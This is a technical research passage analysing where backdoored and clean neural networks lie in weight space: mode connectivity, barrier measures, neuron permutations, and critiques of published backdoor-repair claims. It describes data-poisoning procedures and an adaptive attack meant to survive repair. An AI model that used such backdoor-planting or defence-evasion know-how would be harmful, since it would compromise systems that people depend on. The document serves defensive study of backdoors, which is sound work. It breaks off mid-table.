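# Where backdoors lie in weight space: the loss landscape of backdoored and clean neural networks

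## Backdoors, basins and barriers: the background

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into it. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Most research uses image classifiers, where the trigger may be a small patch in the corner of a photograph and the chosen output is one fixed label, called the target.

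The weights of a trained network are a list of numbers, so a network with a million weights can be treated as a point in a space of a million dimensions. We can then ask where backdoored networks are in that space and how they lie relative to clean ones. This matters in practice because a defender who tries to repair a network by adjusting its weights, or to recognise a backdoored one by looking at its weights, relies on assumptions about where the two kinds of network lie.

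### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The simplest attacks change only the training data. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) followed a procedure from Gu and colleagues, adding a pattern to the bottom right of 10% of the training images and changing the labels of those images to the target label. They then trained the network as usual. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small random batches of examples. Because the pattern perfectly predicts the label in the poisoned examples, the network learns this regularity along with the others in the data.

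Backdoor attacks can also be subtler. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) list triggers that range from pixel squares to real-world objects and invisible patterns, attacks that leave the original labels unchanged, and attacks in which the adversary controls the training procedure. The poisoned share of the data can be small. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used poisoning rates of 10%, 5% and 1% in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*.

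Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs, from classes other than the target, that get the target label. The ASR excludes the target class because a clean network would also give those inputs the target label. If they were included, a perfect clean network would have an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Backdoor error is 1 minus the ASR, or the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails.

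In a typical example, Zhao and colleagues trained two backdoored copies of VGG, an older image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The copies got 15% and 13% of clean test images wrong, against 12% for a network without a backdoor. Nobody would notice the backdoor from clean accuracy alone. On triggered images, the attack failed 0.07% and 2% of the time. It was less reliable when they gave each class its own target label instead of one target for all, failing on about 13% of triggered images.

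### Two landscapes over the same weights

The loss measures how wrong a network is during training. For classifiers, it is usually the log loss (cross-entropy), which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over examples. For a fixed set of examples, the loss depends only on the weights, so it can be pictured as a height above each point in weight space. This surface is called the loss landscape, and SGD trains the network by moving its weights downhill on it.

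The landscape depends on which examples go into the average, and with backdoors two sets of examples matter. Clean loss is the loss on ordinary inputs with their true labels. Triggered loss is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, so it is low where the backdoor works. Both are functions of the same weights. If a fraction p of the training set is poisoned, then SGD is, roughly, descending a blend of the two:

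training loss = (1 − p) · clean loss + p · triggered loss

A backdoored network has low loss on both the clean and the triggered landscapes. A clean network has low loss on the clean landscape but high loss on the triggered one. The same is true of a repaired (or "purified") model, which is a backdoored network whose backdoor has been successfully removed. Peng and colleagues plot the two landscapes as separate surfaces over the same slice of weight space, which is good practice.

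A basin is a connected region of weights where a stated loss is low, so "same basin" has no meaning until the loss is named. For example, the claim that a backdoored network and a clean one lie in different basins is trivially true for triggered loss, because the clean network's triggered loss is high and it therefore isn't in any basin of that loss. For clean loss, the claim is substantive and could easily be false. If both networks are backdoored with the same trigger and target, whether they share a basin is a substantive question for triggered loss too.

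### Curves and straight lines between networks

Research on clean networks supplied the tools. The obvious way to get from one network to another is a straight path. If w₀ and w₁ are the two lists of weights, the path is

w(t) = (1 − t) · w₀ + t · w₁,  for t from 0 to 1,

so that t = 0.5 is the plain average. For two networks trained separately from different random starting weights this usually goes badly. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that between two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 the test error climbed to 90% at the middle of the line, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Newer designs did somewhat better, with worst errors of 80% for a ResNet with 158 layers and 66% for a wide ResNet. From measurements like these one would conclude that each trained network sits at the bottom of its own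 isolated valley.

Garipov and colleagues showed that a slight bend is enough to escape that conclusion. Their quadratic Bezier curve has the same two ends plus one control point c, another full list of weights, which pulls the curve sideways:

w(t) = (1 − t)² · w₀ + 2t(1 − t) · c + t² · w₁

Training changes only c and keeps the ends fixed. At every step the procedure draws a random t, computes the network at that point of the curve, measures its loss and moves c a little to reduce it. The resulting curves had nearly constant training loss and test error from end to end, and a path of two straight segments with one corner also worked. The curves are far from unique. Two runs between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 units apart, put the corner in places 29.6 units apart.

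At about the same time, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same finding with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones and moved each one downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it could not slide back to the ends. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the path averaged 0.032, against 0.016 at the ends and 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The loss rose more, relative to the ends, for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. Its highest training loss on the path was about seven times the value at the ends, and test error rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. They conjectured that the region of weight space below a certain low loss is a single connected component.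 The existence of a low-loss path between two trained networks is now called mode connectivity.

If nearly all well-trained networks belong to one connected region of low clean loss, a backdoored network may well share a clean basin with clean networks in the loose sense, and we would learn little from finding that it does. The procedure of Garipov and colleagues lowers whatever loss the experimenter chooses, so a curve trained on clean data has low clean loss by construction, but its triggered loss could be high or low.

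The stricter test uses only the straight line between two networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of a network at some stage of training and finished training each with the examples in a different random order. They then measured the error along the line between the two results. When they made the copies at the very start of training, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of guessing for every network but the smallest. When they made the copies later, after 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet, the error stayed flat along the line. They called this linear mode connectivity, and counted any rise in error under 2% as flat.

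The result of the straight-line test therefore depends on how much training history the two networks share, which can mislead anyone studying backdoors. A repaired model is derived from the backdoored one and shares most of its history, while a clean network trained from scratch with another random seed does not. The line from a backdoored network to that unrelated clean one will probably cross very high clean loss, but so would a line between two unrelated clean networks, so the high loss may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

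Some of the rise in loss along a straight line between two networks comes from how networks store functions rather than from the functions themselves. Reordering the neurons of a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that, after correcting for this reordering, most networks found by SGD have no barrier between them. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant and dividing those of the next by it also leaves the function unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, because of this rescaling, the loss can rise by an arbitrarily large amount along a straight line between two equally good solutions. It also suggests that SGD reaches only a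 small part of those solutions, which may be why flat lines still occur in practice.

### What counts as a barrier

The barrier of a path is the most by which a loss or error along it exceeds the straight-line interpolation of its two endpoint values:

barrier = maximum over t of { L(w(t)) − [(1 − t) · L(w₀) + t · L(w₁)] }

Entezari and colleagues use this formula for straight paths, as does *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), but it can also be applied to a curve. Other papers use the same name for different quantities. Frankle and colleagues subtracted the plain average of the two endpoint errors from the highest error on the line. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, and Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, also use the average to define the loss barrier, but only for two networks whose losses are about equal. Draxler and colleagues simply reported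 the highest loss on the best path they could find.

The interpolated and averaged versions agree when the endpoints have equal loss. When the endpoint losses differ, the averaged version gives a barrier of at least half the gap between them, because the path includes its endpoints and its highest loss is therefore at least that of the worse one. The gap in triggered loss between a backdoored network and a clean one is large by design, so the averaged version gives a large barrier even if the loss rises linearly along the path. Entezari and colleagues said they changed the formula because a loss that moves linearly from one value to another should count as no barrier.

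Other papers measure the barrier differently. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) evaluates it only at the midpoint. Entezari and colleagues also reported midpoint values, after finding that these differed from the true maximum by less than 0.0001 in their experiments. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) notes that a loss barrier has no upper limit and proposes an accuracy barrier that stays between 0 and 1. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) objects that an absolute rise in error ignores the difficulty of the task. The choice among these measures is mostly a matter of preference for two similar clean networks, but it can determine whether a barrier exists at all between a backdoored and a clean network, as a toy example shows.

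### A network with two weights

Let the whole network be a score with two weights, a and b:

score = a · x + b · z

Here x is the real feature, either +1 or −1, and the true label is the sign of x. The input z is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "+1" when the score is positive and "−1" when it is negative, and the attacker wants "+1". We set a = 2 throughout. The backdoored model has b = 5, and the clean model has b = 0.

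Without the trigger, z is 0, so b has no effect. Both models have 100% clean accuracy and a clean log loss of ln(1 + e⁻²), about 0.13. Along the straight line from the backdoored model at t = 0 to the clean one at t = 1, only b changes, as 5(1 − t), so the clean loss stays at about 0.13. The two models therefore share a basin of clean loss that is flat along this line.

Only the triggered inputs with x = −1 test the backdoor. Their score is −2 + 5(1 − t), or 3 − 5t, so the attack always works until the score crosses zero at t = 0.6 and never works after that. The log loss for the attacker's label is ln(1 + e^(5t − 3)).

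| Position t | Score | Backdoor error | Interpolated error | Triggered log loss | Interpolated log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.09 |
| just past 0.6 | just below 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Just past t = 0.6 the backdoor error is 1 while its interpolation is only 0.6, which gives a barrier of 0.4. The triggered log loss lies below its interpolation everywhere between the ends of the same path, so its barrier is zero. The loss can't have a barrier here because it is a convex function of the score, and the score changes linearly along the path.

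The other definitions give different results. With the plain average of the endpoints as the baseline, the barrier is 0.5 in error and 1.04 in log loss, although no point on the path is worse than the clean endpoint. At the midpoint alone there is no barrier by either measure, because the switch happens later, at t = 0.6. Entezari and colleagues could safely check only the midpoint for pairs of clean networks, but doing so here would miss the barrier.

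The error on this path switches once, without rising to a peak and falling again, and the barrier of 0.4 is 1 minus the position of the switch. Strengthening the backdoor to b = 20 moves the switch to t = 0.9 and lowers the barrier to 0.1, while weakening it to b = 2.5 raises the barrier to 0.8. A larger error barrier therefore goes with a weaker backdoor, which the word "barrier" does not suggest. In a real test set, the triggered inputs would switch at different points, so the error would climb gradually. If the switching points were spread evenly along the line, the error barrier would disappear.

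The example is artificial. It gives the trigger its own weight, whereas a real network uses the same weights for many features. Scores in a real network also don't change linearly along a straight line in weight space, so the loss on triggered inputs can rise partway along it too. But in full-size networks, too, a path can have a barrier in one measure and not in another. Zhao and colleagues connected an ordinary classifier to one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Along a path trained on the standard loss, they found no barrier in that loss but a clear one in the loss on adversarial examples.

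### Three candidate pictures

Three pictures of the geometry are in play, and they predict different measurements.

If backdoored and clean networks lie in separate basins, backdoored networks have their own regions of low clean loss. Clean loss should then rise between a backdoored network and a clean or repaired relative, even when the two share a starting point, and it should rise more than it does between two comparable clean networks. Papers on repair commonly refer to basins, but they often mean basins of triggered loss. For example, Min and colleagues are describing triggered loss when they write that a lasting repair must move well away from "the basin with high ASR".

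The offset picture extends the two-weight example to a full network. In this picture, clean and backdoored networks share one basin of clean loss, and the backdoor is a displacement within it. Adding that displacement to the clean weights lowers triggered loss and barely changes clean loss. It might then be possible to isolate the displacement by subtracting one set of weights from another, and to remove the backdoor by subtracting the displacement. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, scored 14 attacks on a ResNet-18 for orthogonality and linearity, both of which one would want such an offset to have.

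The remaining possibility is that no region or direction in weight space separates backdoored networks from clean ones in general. A backdoored network may still be displaced from its clean twin, but the displacement would depend on the attack, the architecture and the random seed, and many different weight settings could implement the same backdoored function. A rule for identifying backdoored weights learned on one collection of networks would then fail on another.

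## Neuron permutations: one backdoor in many basins

All three pictures describe where backdoored networks lie relative to clean ones. They are hard to test because reordering a layer's neurons leaves the network's function, including any backdoor, unchanged, so an enormous number of weight settings compute the same function.

### Swapping neurons in a small network

The two-weight example can be rebuilt with a hidden layer of four neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. This time the backdoor has strength 3:

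score = 2 · ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(−x) + 3 · ReLU(z) + 0 · ReLU(0)

The first two terms add up to 2x, so the score is 2x + 3z. The third neuron detects the trigger, and the fourth is spare. A triggered input with x = −1 gets a score of 1, so the attack works. The table gives the weights of this network and of a copy with neurons 3 and 4 swapped.

| Neuron | Original: from x | from z | to score | Copy: from x | from z | to score |
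|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The two "from" columns are the first weight matrix, W₁, and the "to score" column is the second, W₂, written downwards instead of across. For any reordering we can write

W₁′ = P · W₁ and W₂′ = W₂ · Pᵀ

where P is a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that shuffles the rows, and Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. The function stays the same because ReLU treats each neuron separately.

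On the straight line between the two networks, the attack works perfectly at both ends but fails in the middle. At position t, the trigger adds 3 · [(1 − t)² + t²] to the score, which is 3 at the ends but only 1.5 at the midpoint, so the attack fails between about t = 0.21 and t = 0.79. The clean loss is constant along the whole line.

Swapping neurons 1 and 2 instead makes their weights cancel at the midpoint, leaving a score of 3z, so accuracy on clean inputs falls to chance while the attack still succeeds. A permutation can thus raise either loss along a straight line, depending on which neurons it moves.

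A path with corners avoids the problem in the first example. We can give neuron 4 the incoming weights of neuron 3, then shift neuron 3's outgoing weight to neuron 4, and then set neuron 3's incoming weights to zero. The function never changes along the way. Entezari and colleagues cite a more general result by Şimşek and colleagues: one extra neuron per layer can be enough to join all the permuted copies of a minimal solution into a single connected set. Without spare capacity, the copies can be disconnected. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* describes networks without ReLU or any other nonlinearity in which some pairs of good solutions can be connected by a path of equally good solutions only after one of the pair is permuted.

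In papers on permutations, "the same basin" therefore usually means that the loss has no barrier along the straight line between two networks, which is stricter than both lying in one connected region of low loss. In this sense, one network has copies in a great many basins. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ reorderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for a ResNet-50, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. The random seed alone determines which copy training reaches.

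### Aligning networks, and how the conjecture stands

Neuron alignment reverses the shuffling. Given two separately trained networks, it looks for a reordering of the second that brings its neurons into line with those of the first. Ainsworth and colleagues compared three ways to do so:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons that respond similarly. Each layer is a standard assignment problem with a fast exact solution.
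- Weight matching uses no data and makes the two lists of weights as similar as possible. The exact problem is intractable for deeper networks, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.
- The third method learns the reordering by reducing the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the lowest barriers but was by far the slowest.

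Entezari and colleagues formally stated their no-barrier conjecture only for sufficiently wide networks. They could not search all the reorderings, so their main evidence was indirect. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers between networks trained from different seeds looked much like those between random permutations of a single trained network. Their proof covers only untrained networks with one hidden layer.

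Ainsworth and colleagues then aligned separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found no barrier between them. On ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier but didn't remove it. They also constructed good solutions that no permutation can connect by a straight line without a barrier. These don't refute the conjecture, because SGD did not find them, but they matter for backdoors because an attacker who controls training need not use ordinary SGD.

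Kiss and colleagues note that the original demonstration needed layer normalization and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues extended the result to batch normalization and to networks without normalization. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), they had found that averaging even well-aligned networks can leave neurons whose activations hardly vary from input to input, and they corrected this by rescaling the activations. The first demonstration for transformers came in 2025 from Theus and colleagues, who needed a broader class of symmetries than permutations. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), however, found permutations sufficient for networks that route each input to a few of many subnetworks.

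The theory has advanced mostly in small cases. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network, and found that the barrier left after permutation does not simply shrink as the network gets wider. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes versions of the conjecture of different strength. The weak version allows a different permutation for each pair of networks. The formal statement by Entezari and colleagues requires one permuted version of a network to connect with every other solution, unpermuted. Two straight segments through that network would then join any two solutions without permuting either.

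*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly summarises that straight lines typically fail to connect networks when the raw weights are used, but often succeed once symmetries are accounted for. "Often" is about right, because the evidence is weakest for networks of ordinary width, like those in most backdoor experiments.

### A curve to a permuted copy

Peng and colleagues started from the repair method of Zhao and colleagues, which trains a curve on clean data and takes a network from partway along it. When they ran the curve from a backdoored network to a lightly fine-tuned copy of itself, triggered loss stayed low along the curve. They concluded that the two ends were in the same basin and that nothing in the training pushed the curve out of it. So they used alignment in reverse, replacing the fine-tuned copy with one permuted to be as badly aligned with the original as possible.

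The defender has 5% of the clean training data and repeats the following steps three times in the CIFAR-10 experiments:

1. Copy the network and reorder each layer so that its activations on clean images differ as much as possible from the original's. The copy still computes the same function, and the backdoor works as before.
2. Train a quadratic Bezier curve between the network and its copy on clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4.
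3. Reorder the neurons of that network to align it with the starting network again.
4. Train a second curve, also on clean data, from the starting network to the re-aligned one. Take the network at t = 0.4, fine-tune it briefly and start the next round from there.

On the first curve, triggered loss rises sharply, but clean loss also rises, so a network from the middle would perform poorly on its ordinary task. On the second curve, much of the clean accuracy is recovered, and triggered loss still rises. The results below are for a PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% of the training data poisoned. BadNets uses a white square as its trigger, Blended overlays a faint Hello Kitty image on the whole picture, and SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.

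| Attack | ASR before repair | ASR, ordinary curve | ASR, two-stage method | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy, two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74% | 7.62% | 1.90% | 92.64% | 89.19% |
| Blended | 99.61% | 99.01% | 10.53% | 93.66% | 90.14% |
| SSBA | 94.91% | 92.06% | 2.18% | 93.27% | 89.43% |

The ordinary curve nearly removes the BadNets backdoor and barely weakens the other two. The gap between the methods is large, but the table compares one curve with six, plus fine-tuning between rounds. Peng and colleagues say that a single round is not enough to remove the backdoor. Comparing individual curves gives better evidence about geometry. Both the ASR and clean accuracy fall faster towards the middle of the first curve to the permuted copy than they do on the ordinary curve.

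The ordinary curve's failures also depend on the architecture. Against LF, an attack that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, the curve left an ASR of 97.32% on the PreAct-ResNet18 but only 1.02% on a VGG19 at the same poisoning rate. For BadNets the order reverses, with 7.62% on the ResNet and 55.21% on the VGG19. These results fit better with the picture in which the geometry varies with the attack and architecture. We would not see them if a fine-tuned copy and the clean-data curve always stayed in the backdoored network's basin of triggered loss.

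Peng and colleagues attribute the permuted copy's large effect to the combination of the permutation and training only on clean data. This may have a simple explanation. The curve starts as a straight line, so its middle initially averages mismatched neurons, which damages whatever the network had learned. Training on clean data then restores performance on the ordinary task, but nothing in that data restores the backdoor.

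Their experiments on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, support this reading. They repaired its image encoder using MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, then tested CLIP's image classification without further training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 99.39% to 1.28%, but accuracy also fell, from 69.95% to 41.59%. On VOC 2007, whose images resemble those in MS-COCO, accuracy rose from 71.22% to 75.08%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model forgot features that MS-COCO does not use. If so, the repair erased both the backdoor and these features because the repair data did not maintain them. The ordinary curve reduced both CIFAR-10 figures less, leaving accuracy at 62.51% and the attack success rate at 99.10%.

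### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns three well-trained networks, A, B and C, and a dataset. Suppose that at every layer, the activations of B on that dataset are at least as close to those of A as the activations of C are. Under some further conditions on the sizes of the weights, the average losses along the two curves have upper bounds in a definite order:

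loss(A to B) ≤ U(A, B),  loss(A to C) ≤ U(A, C),  and U(A, B) ≤ U(A, C)

Corollary 4.3 applies this to permutations. The bound is lowest when B is aligned with A, higher when B is left as it is, and highest when B is deliberately misaligned.

The theorem orders upper bounds on the losses, not the losses themselves. The curve with the higher bound can still have the lower loss, for example if its loss is 0.1 under a bound of 10 and the other curve's is 0.9 under a bound of 1. Proving that the backdoor must fail would require a lower bound on triggered loss, which the paper does not give. The proof therefore supports the claim in the list of contributions that the method raises the upper bound, but not the abstract's claim that it provably "amplifies the loss on poisoned samples".

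The result also does not distinguish clean data from triggered data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment loosens the bound for both, which is why they need a second stage. The proof uses the size of the curve's bend but nothing about the data that shaped it, so it would give the same bounds for a curve trained on poisoned images.

The method also does not guarantee the conditions these results require. The theorem assumes that the two curves bend by the same amount at every layer, but the training procedure does not enforce this. The corollary assumes that each permutation is the best or worst possible one on the dataset in question. The defender computes the permutations on clean images, so even the order of the bounds may not hold for triggered images.

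To test the defence against an attacker who anticipates it, Peng and colleagues trained a backdoored network, its permuted partner and the curve between them together on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The curve had low triggered loss throughout, so the bound doesn't rule out a low-loss path for the backdoor between badly aligned networks. The defence still cut the ASR of this version of BadNets from 91.26% to 2.07%, because the defender's own curve took a different route through high triggered loss. This is good evidence that clean-data training tends to lead away from the backdoor in these networks. It also means that the method's success can't be due to an unavoidable barrier between the two basins.

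### No fixed position for a backdoor

Permutation symmetry alone guarantees that a backdoored network and its permuted copy have the same clean accuracy and the same ASR. The two can still be in different basins of both losses, in the straight-line sense, so a backdoor can't be identified with one absolute position in weight space. Claims that repaired models lie in another basin call for the same caution, because moving to another basin does not in itself change what a network does.

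The backdoor also doesn't correspond to one fixed direction in weight space, because permuting the neurons changes the direction. The backdoored four-neuron network differs from a clean one only in the outgoing weight of 3 on neuron 3. In the permuted copy, neuron 3 is the spare neuron and neuron 4 detects the trigger. Subtracting the original difference from this copy changes the spare neuron's weight, which has no effect, and leaves the trigger detector intact. A backdoor can be a fixed offset only between networks whose neurons are in the same order, such as a network and a fine-tuned version of it.

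Reordering neurons leaves some properties of the weights unchanged, including the overall size of each layer's weights and the distribution of their values. Backdoored networks could in principle share a signature in these properties, so symmetry alone doesn't establish the third picture, in which nothing in weight space separates backdoored from clean networks in general.

If the conjecture about aligned networks holds for two networks trained separately on the same poisoned data, their training loss should stay low along the line between them after alignment. Training loss is a weighted average of clean and triggered loss, so triggered loss can be at most the training loss divided by the poisoned share. With 5% poisoning, a training loss of 0.01 limits triggered loss to at most 0.2. With 1% poisoning, the limit is 1, so the attack could still fail on many inputs.

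It applies less clearly to a clean network and a backdoored one, because they learned from different data. Ainsworth and colleagues merged aligned networks trained on independent datasets, and the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy. This makes it plausible that a clean and a backdoored network also share a basin of clean loss, but Peng and colleagues aligned backdoored networks only with networks related to them.

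A direct test would be to train a clean and a backdoored network from different seeds, align them, and measure both losses along the straight line between them. The alignment method would matter. In the four-neuron network, the trigger detector and the spare neuron both output zero on every clean input, so activation matching on clean data can't tell them apart. Two backdoored networks aligned this way could have flat clean loss between them while the attack fails midway, just because their trigger detectors ended up in different positions. The comparison therefore needs a control pair of backdoored networks as well as a pair of clean ones. If clean loss rose more between the clean and the backdoored network than within either pair, that would favour separate basins. If clean loss stayed as flat as within the pairs while the ASR fell, that would favour an offset within one basin.

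## Straight lines between backdoored and repaired models

A repaired model starts as a copy of the backdoored one, so its neurons normally stay in the same order and we can draw a straight line between the two models without aligning them first. Min and colleagues drew many such lines and concluded that backdoored and repaired models lie in "two distinct loss basins", the most explicit claim of separate basins in research on backdoors. Their measurements are valuable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, and one in their appendix counts against it.

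### Backdoor error along the line

Min and colleagues planted backdoors with four attacks: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC. LC adds its trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. The main experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. Min and colleagues repeated these experiments with other poisoning rates, two larger networks and two harder datasets.

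They then repaired each network with five existing methods. ANP removes neurons. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the network on a small set of clean images. BTI-DBF reconstructs an approximate trigger from the network, then fine-tunes the network on clean images and images that carry this trigger.

They also made a sixth repair that no real defender could make, because it requires knowing the trigger. They put the trigger on 10% of the clean tuning images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They call this exact purification.

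Min and colleagues measured backdoor error along the straight line from the backdoored model (t = 0) to each repaired model (t = 1), averaging over the attacks. On the lines to the five ordinary repairs, the ASR rises above 20% once t falls below 0.5. On the line to the true-trigger repair, it stays at or below 2% until t falls below 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored model. Min and colleagues interpret all of these curves as large barriers, and therefore as evidence of separate basins.

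They also drew straight lines from the true-trigger repair to each of the ordinary repairs. Backdoor error stayed high along every line, with no barrier, and they concluded that the repaired models share a basin.

### Is the rise a barrier?

Backdoor error, which is one minus the ASR, has a barrier along the line between the backdoored and repaired models when measured against linear interpolation of its endpoint values. For the ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, the true-trigger repair lowers the average ASR from 99.09% to 1.34%, so backdoor error rises from 0.01 to 0.99. A fifth of the way from the backdoored model to the repaired one, the interpolated error is about 0.20 and the measured error is at least 0.98, so the barrier is at least 0.78. For the ordinary repairs, an ASR of about 20% at the midpoint would mean an error of about 0.8, compared with an interpolated error of 0.5, so the barrier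 would be at least 0.3.

But these numbers don't show a ridge between two valleys. Min and colleagues chose one endpoint where the attack works and another where it fails, so backdoor error has to rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 somewhere in between. In the two-weight example, the barrier was 1 minus the position of the switch, and the same rule gives about 0.8 for a switch at t = 0.2. The most thorough repair has the largest barrier because the attack stops working soon after the line leaves the backdoored model.

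Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use a different baseline and measure how far a curve rises above its worse endpoint. By that measure, the line to the true-trigger repair has a barrier of at most 0.01, because backdoor error can't exceed 1 and is already 0.99 at the repaired end. Under the other baseline, the same line has a barrier of 0.78.

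The claim that backdoored and repaired models lie in separate basins of triggered loss is trivial, as it is for any backdoored and clean network, because if a repaired model shared the backdoored model's basin, the repair would have failed.

The claim that the repaired models share a basin has a related problem. High backdoor error only means that the attack fails, which also happens on a broken network. On CIFAR-10, a network that guessed at random would give the target label to about a tenth of the triggered images, so its backdoor error would be about 0.9. The line between two repaired models could therefore pass through badly damaged networks and still look nearly flat by this measure. We need the clean loss or the clean error to tell whether two models share a basin in any useful sense.

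### Clean error on the same lines

Min and colleagues did measure clean error for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. They report in an appendix that they found almost no barrier for any of the repair methods they plotted.

Clean error shows no clear rise along these lines, contrary to what the separate-basins picture predicts. The choice of baseline hardly matters, because the two ends have similar clean accuracy, 94.57% on average for the backdoored models and 93.52% after the true-trigger repair. In the straight-line sense, then, the backdoored and repaired networks in this experiment share a basin of clean error. The backdoor switches off once along the same line, as the offset picture predicts.

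Clean error is a coarser measure than clean loss, since a network can become less confident without changing its answers. The larger limitation is that a repaired model is usually a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored one. Min and colleagues cite Neyshabur and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in one flat basin near those weights. Clean error may therefore stay flat along the line because repair changes the weights so little, and this flatness does not show where a network trained only on clean data would have ended up.

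A fairer comparison would copy a half-trained network, finish training one copy on clean data and the other on poisoned data, and measure clean loss along the line between the results. The baseline would be two copies that both finish on clean data, with the examples in different orders. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The nearest published observation is in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021), which reports that poisoned training started from a well-trained clean network tends to end at a backdoored solution much closer to the starting point than other backdoored solutions are. This is consistent with the backdoor being an offset from the clean weights. However, there can still be a loss barrier between two nearby points, and a network that has already finished clean training is less able to move to a distant solution than one trained on poisoned data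 from early on.

Cheng and Amiri also had to follow two loss landscapes over the same weights when they studied machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data (the forget set) from a model while preserving what it learned from the rest (the retain set). They counted a rise in loss on the retain set as a barrier, and also a fall in loss on the forget set, since a good unlearned model should do badly there. They found curves that were smooth by both criteria between many pairs of unlearned models.

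Models on a single smooth curve could still differ greatly. With one method on a collection of news articles, the scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge barely changed along the curve, while a measure of privacy leakage swung between +100 and −100. Change was also uneven along the straight line from the original model to an unlearned one, where the model lost its memorised wording first and the deeper knowledge only later. Cheng and Amiri treat this as uneven progress from one model to the other and do not infer that the two lie in separate basins. The sudden rise in backdoor error can be read the same way.

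### Relearning as a measure of distance

If backdoored and repaired models share a basin of clean loss, we can ask how far a repair has moved the weights past the point where the backdoor stops working. The straight lines between the models answer this only partly, because t measures position as a fraction of each line's length, and two repairs may have moved the weights by different amounts. Min and colleagues also ran a relearning test, which measures how easily a repaired model relearns its backdoor.

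Min and colleagues trained each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five epochs on 1,000 images. Between 1 and 10 of these had the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest were clean, to preserve the model's ordinary accuracy. The table gives the ASR before and after this relearning for the ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning. The last row is a repair method they designed.

| Model | BadNets (5 triggered images) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
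|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| True-trigger repair | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
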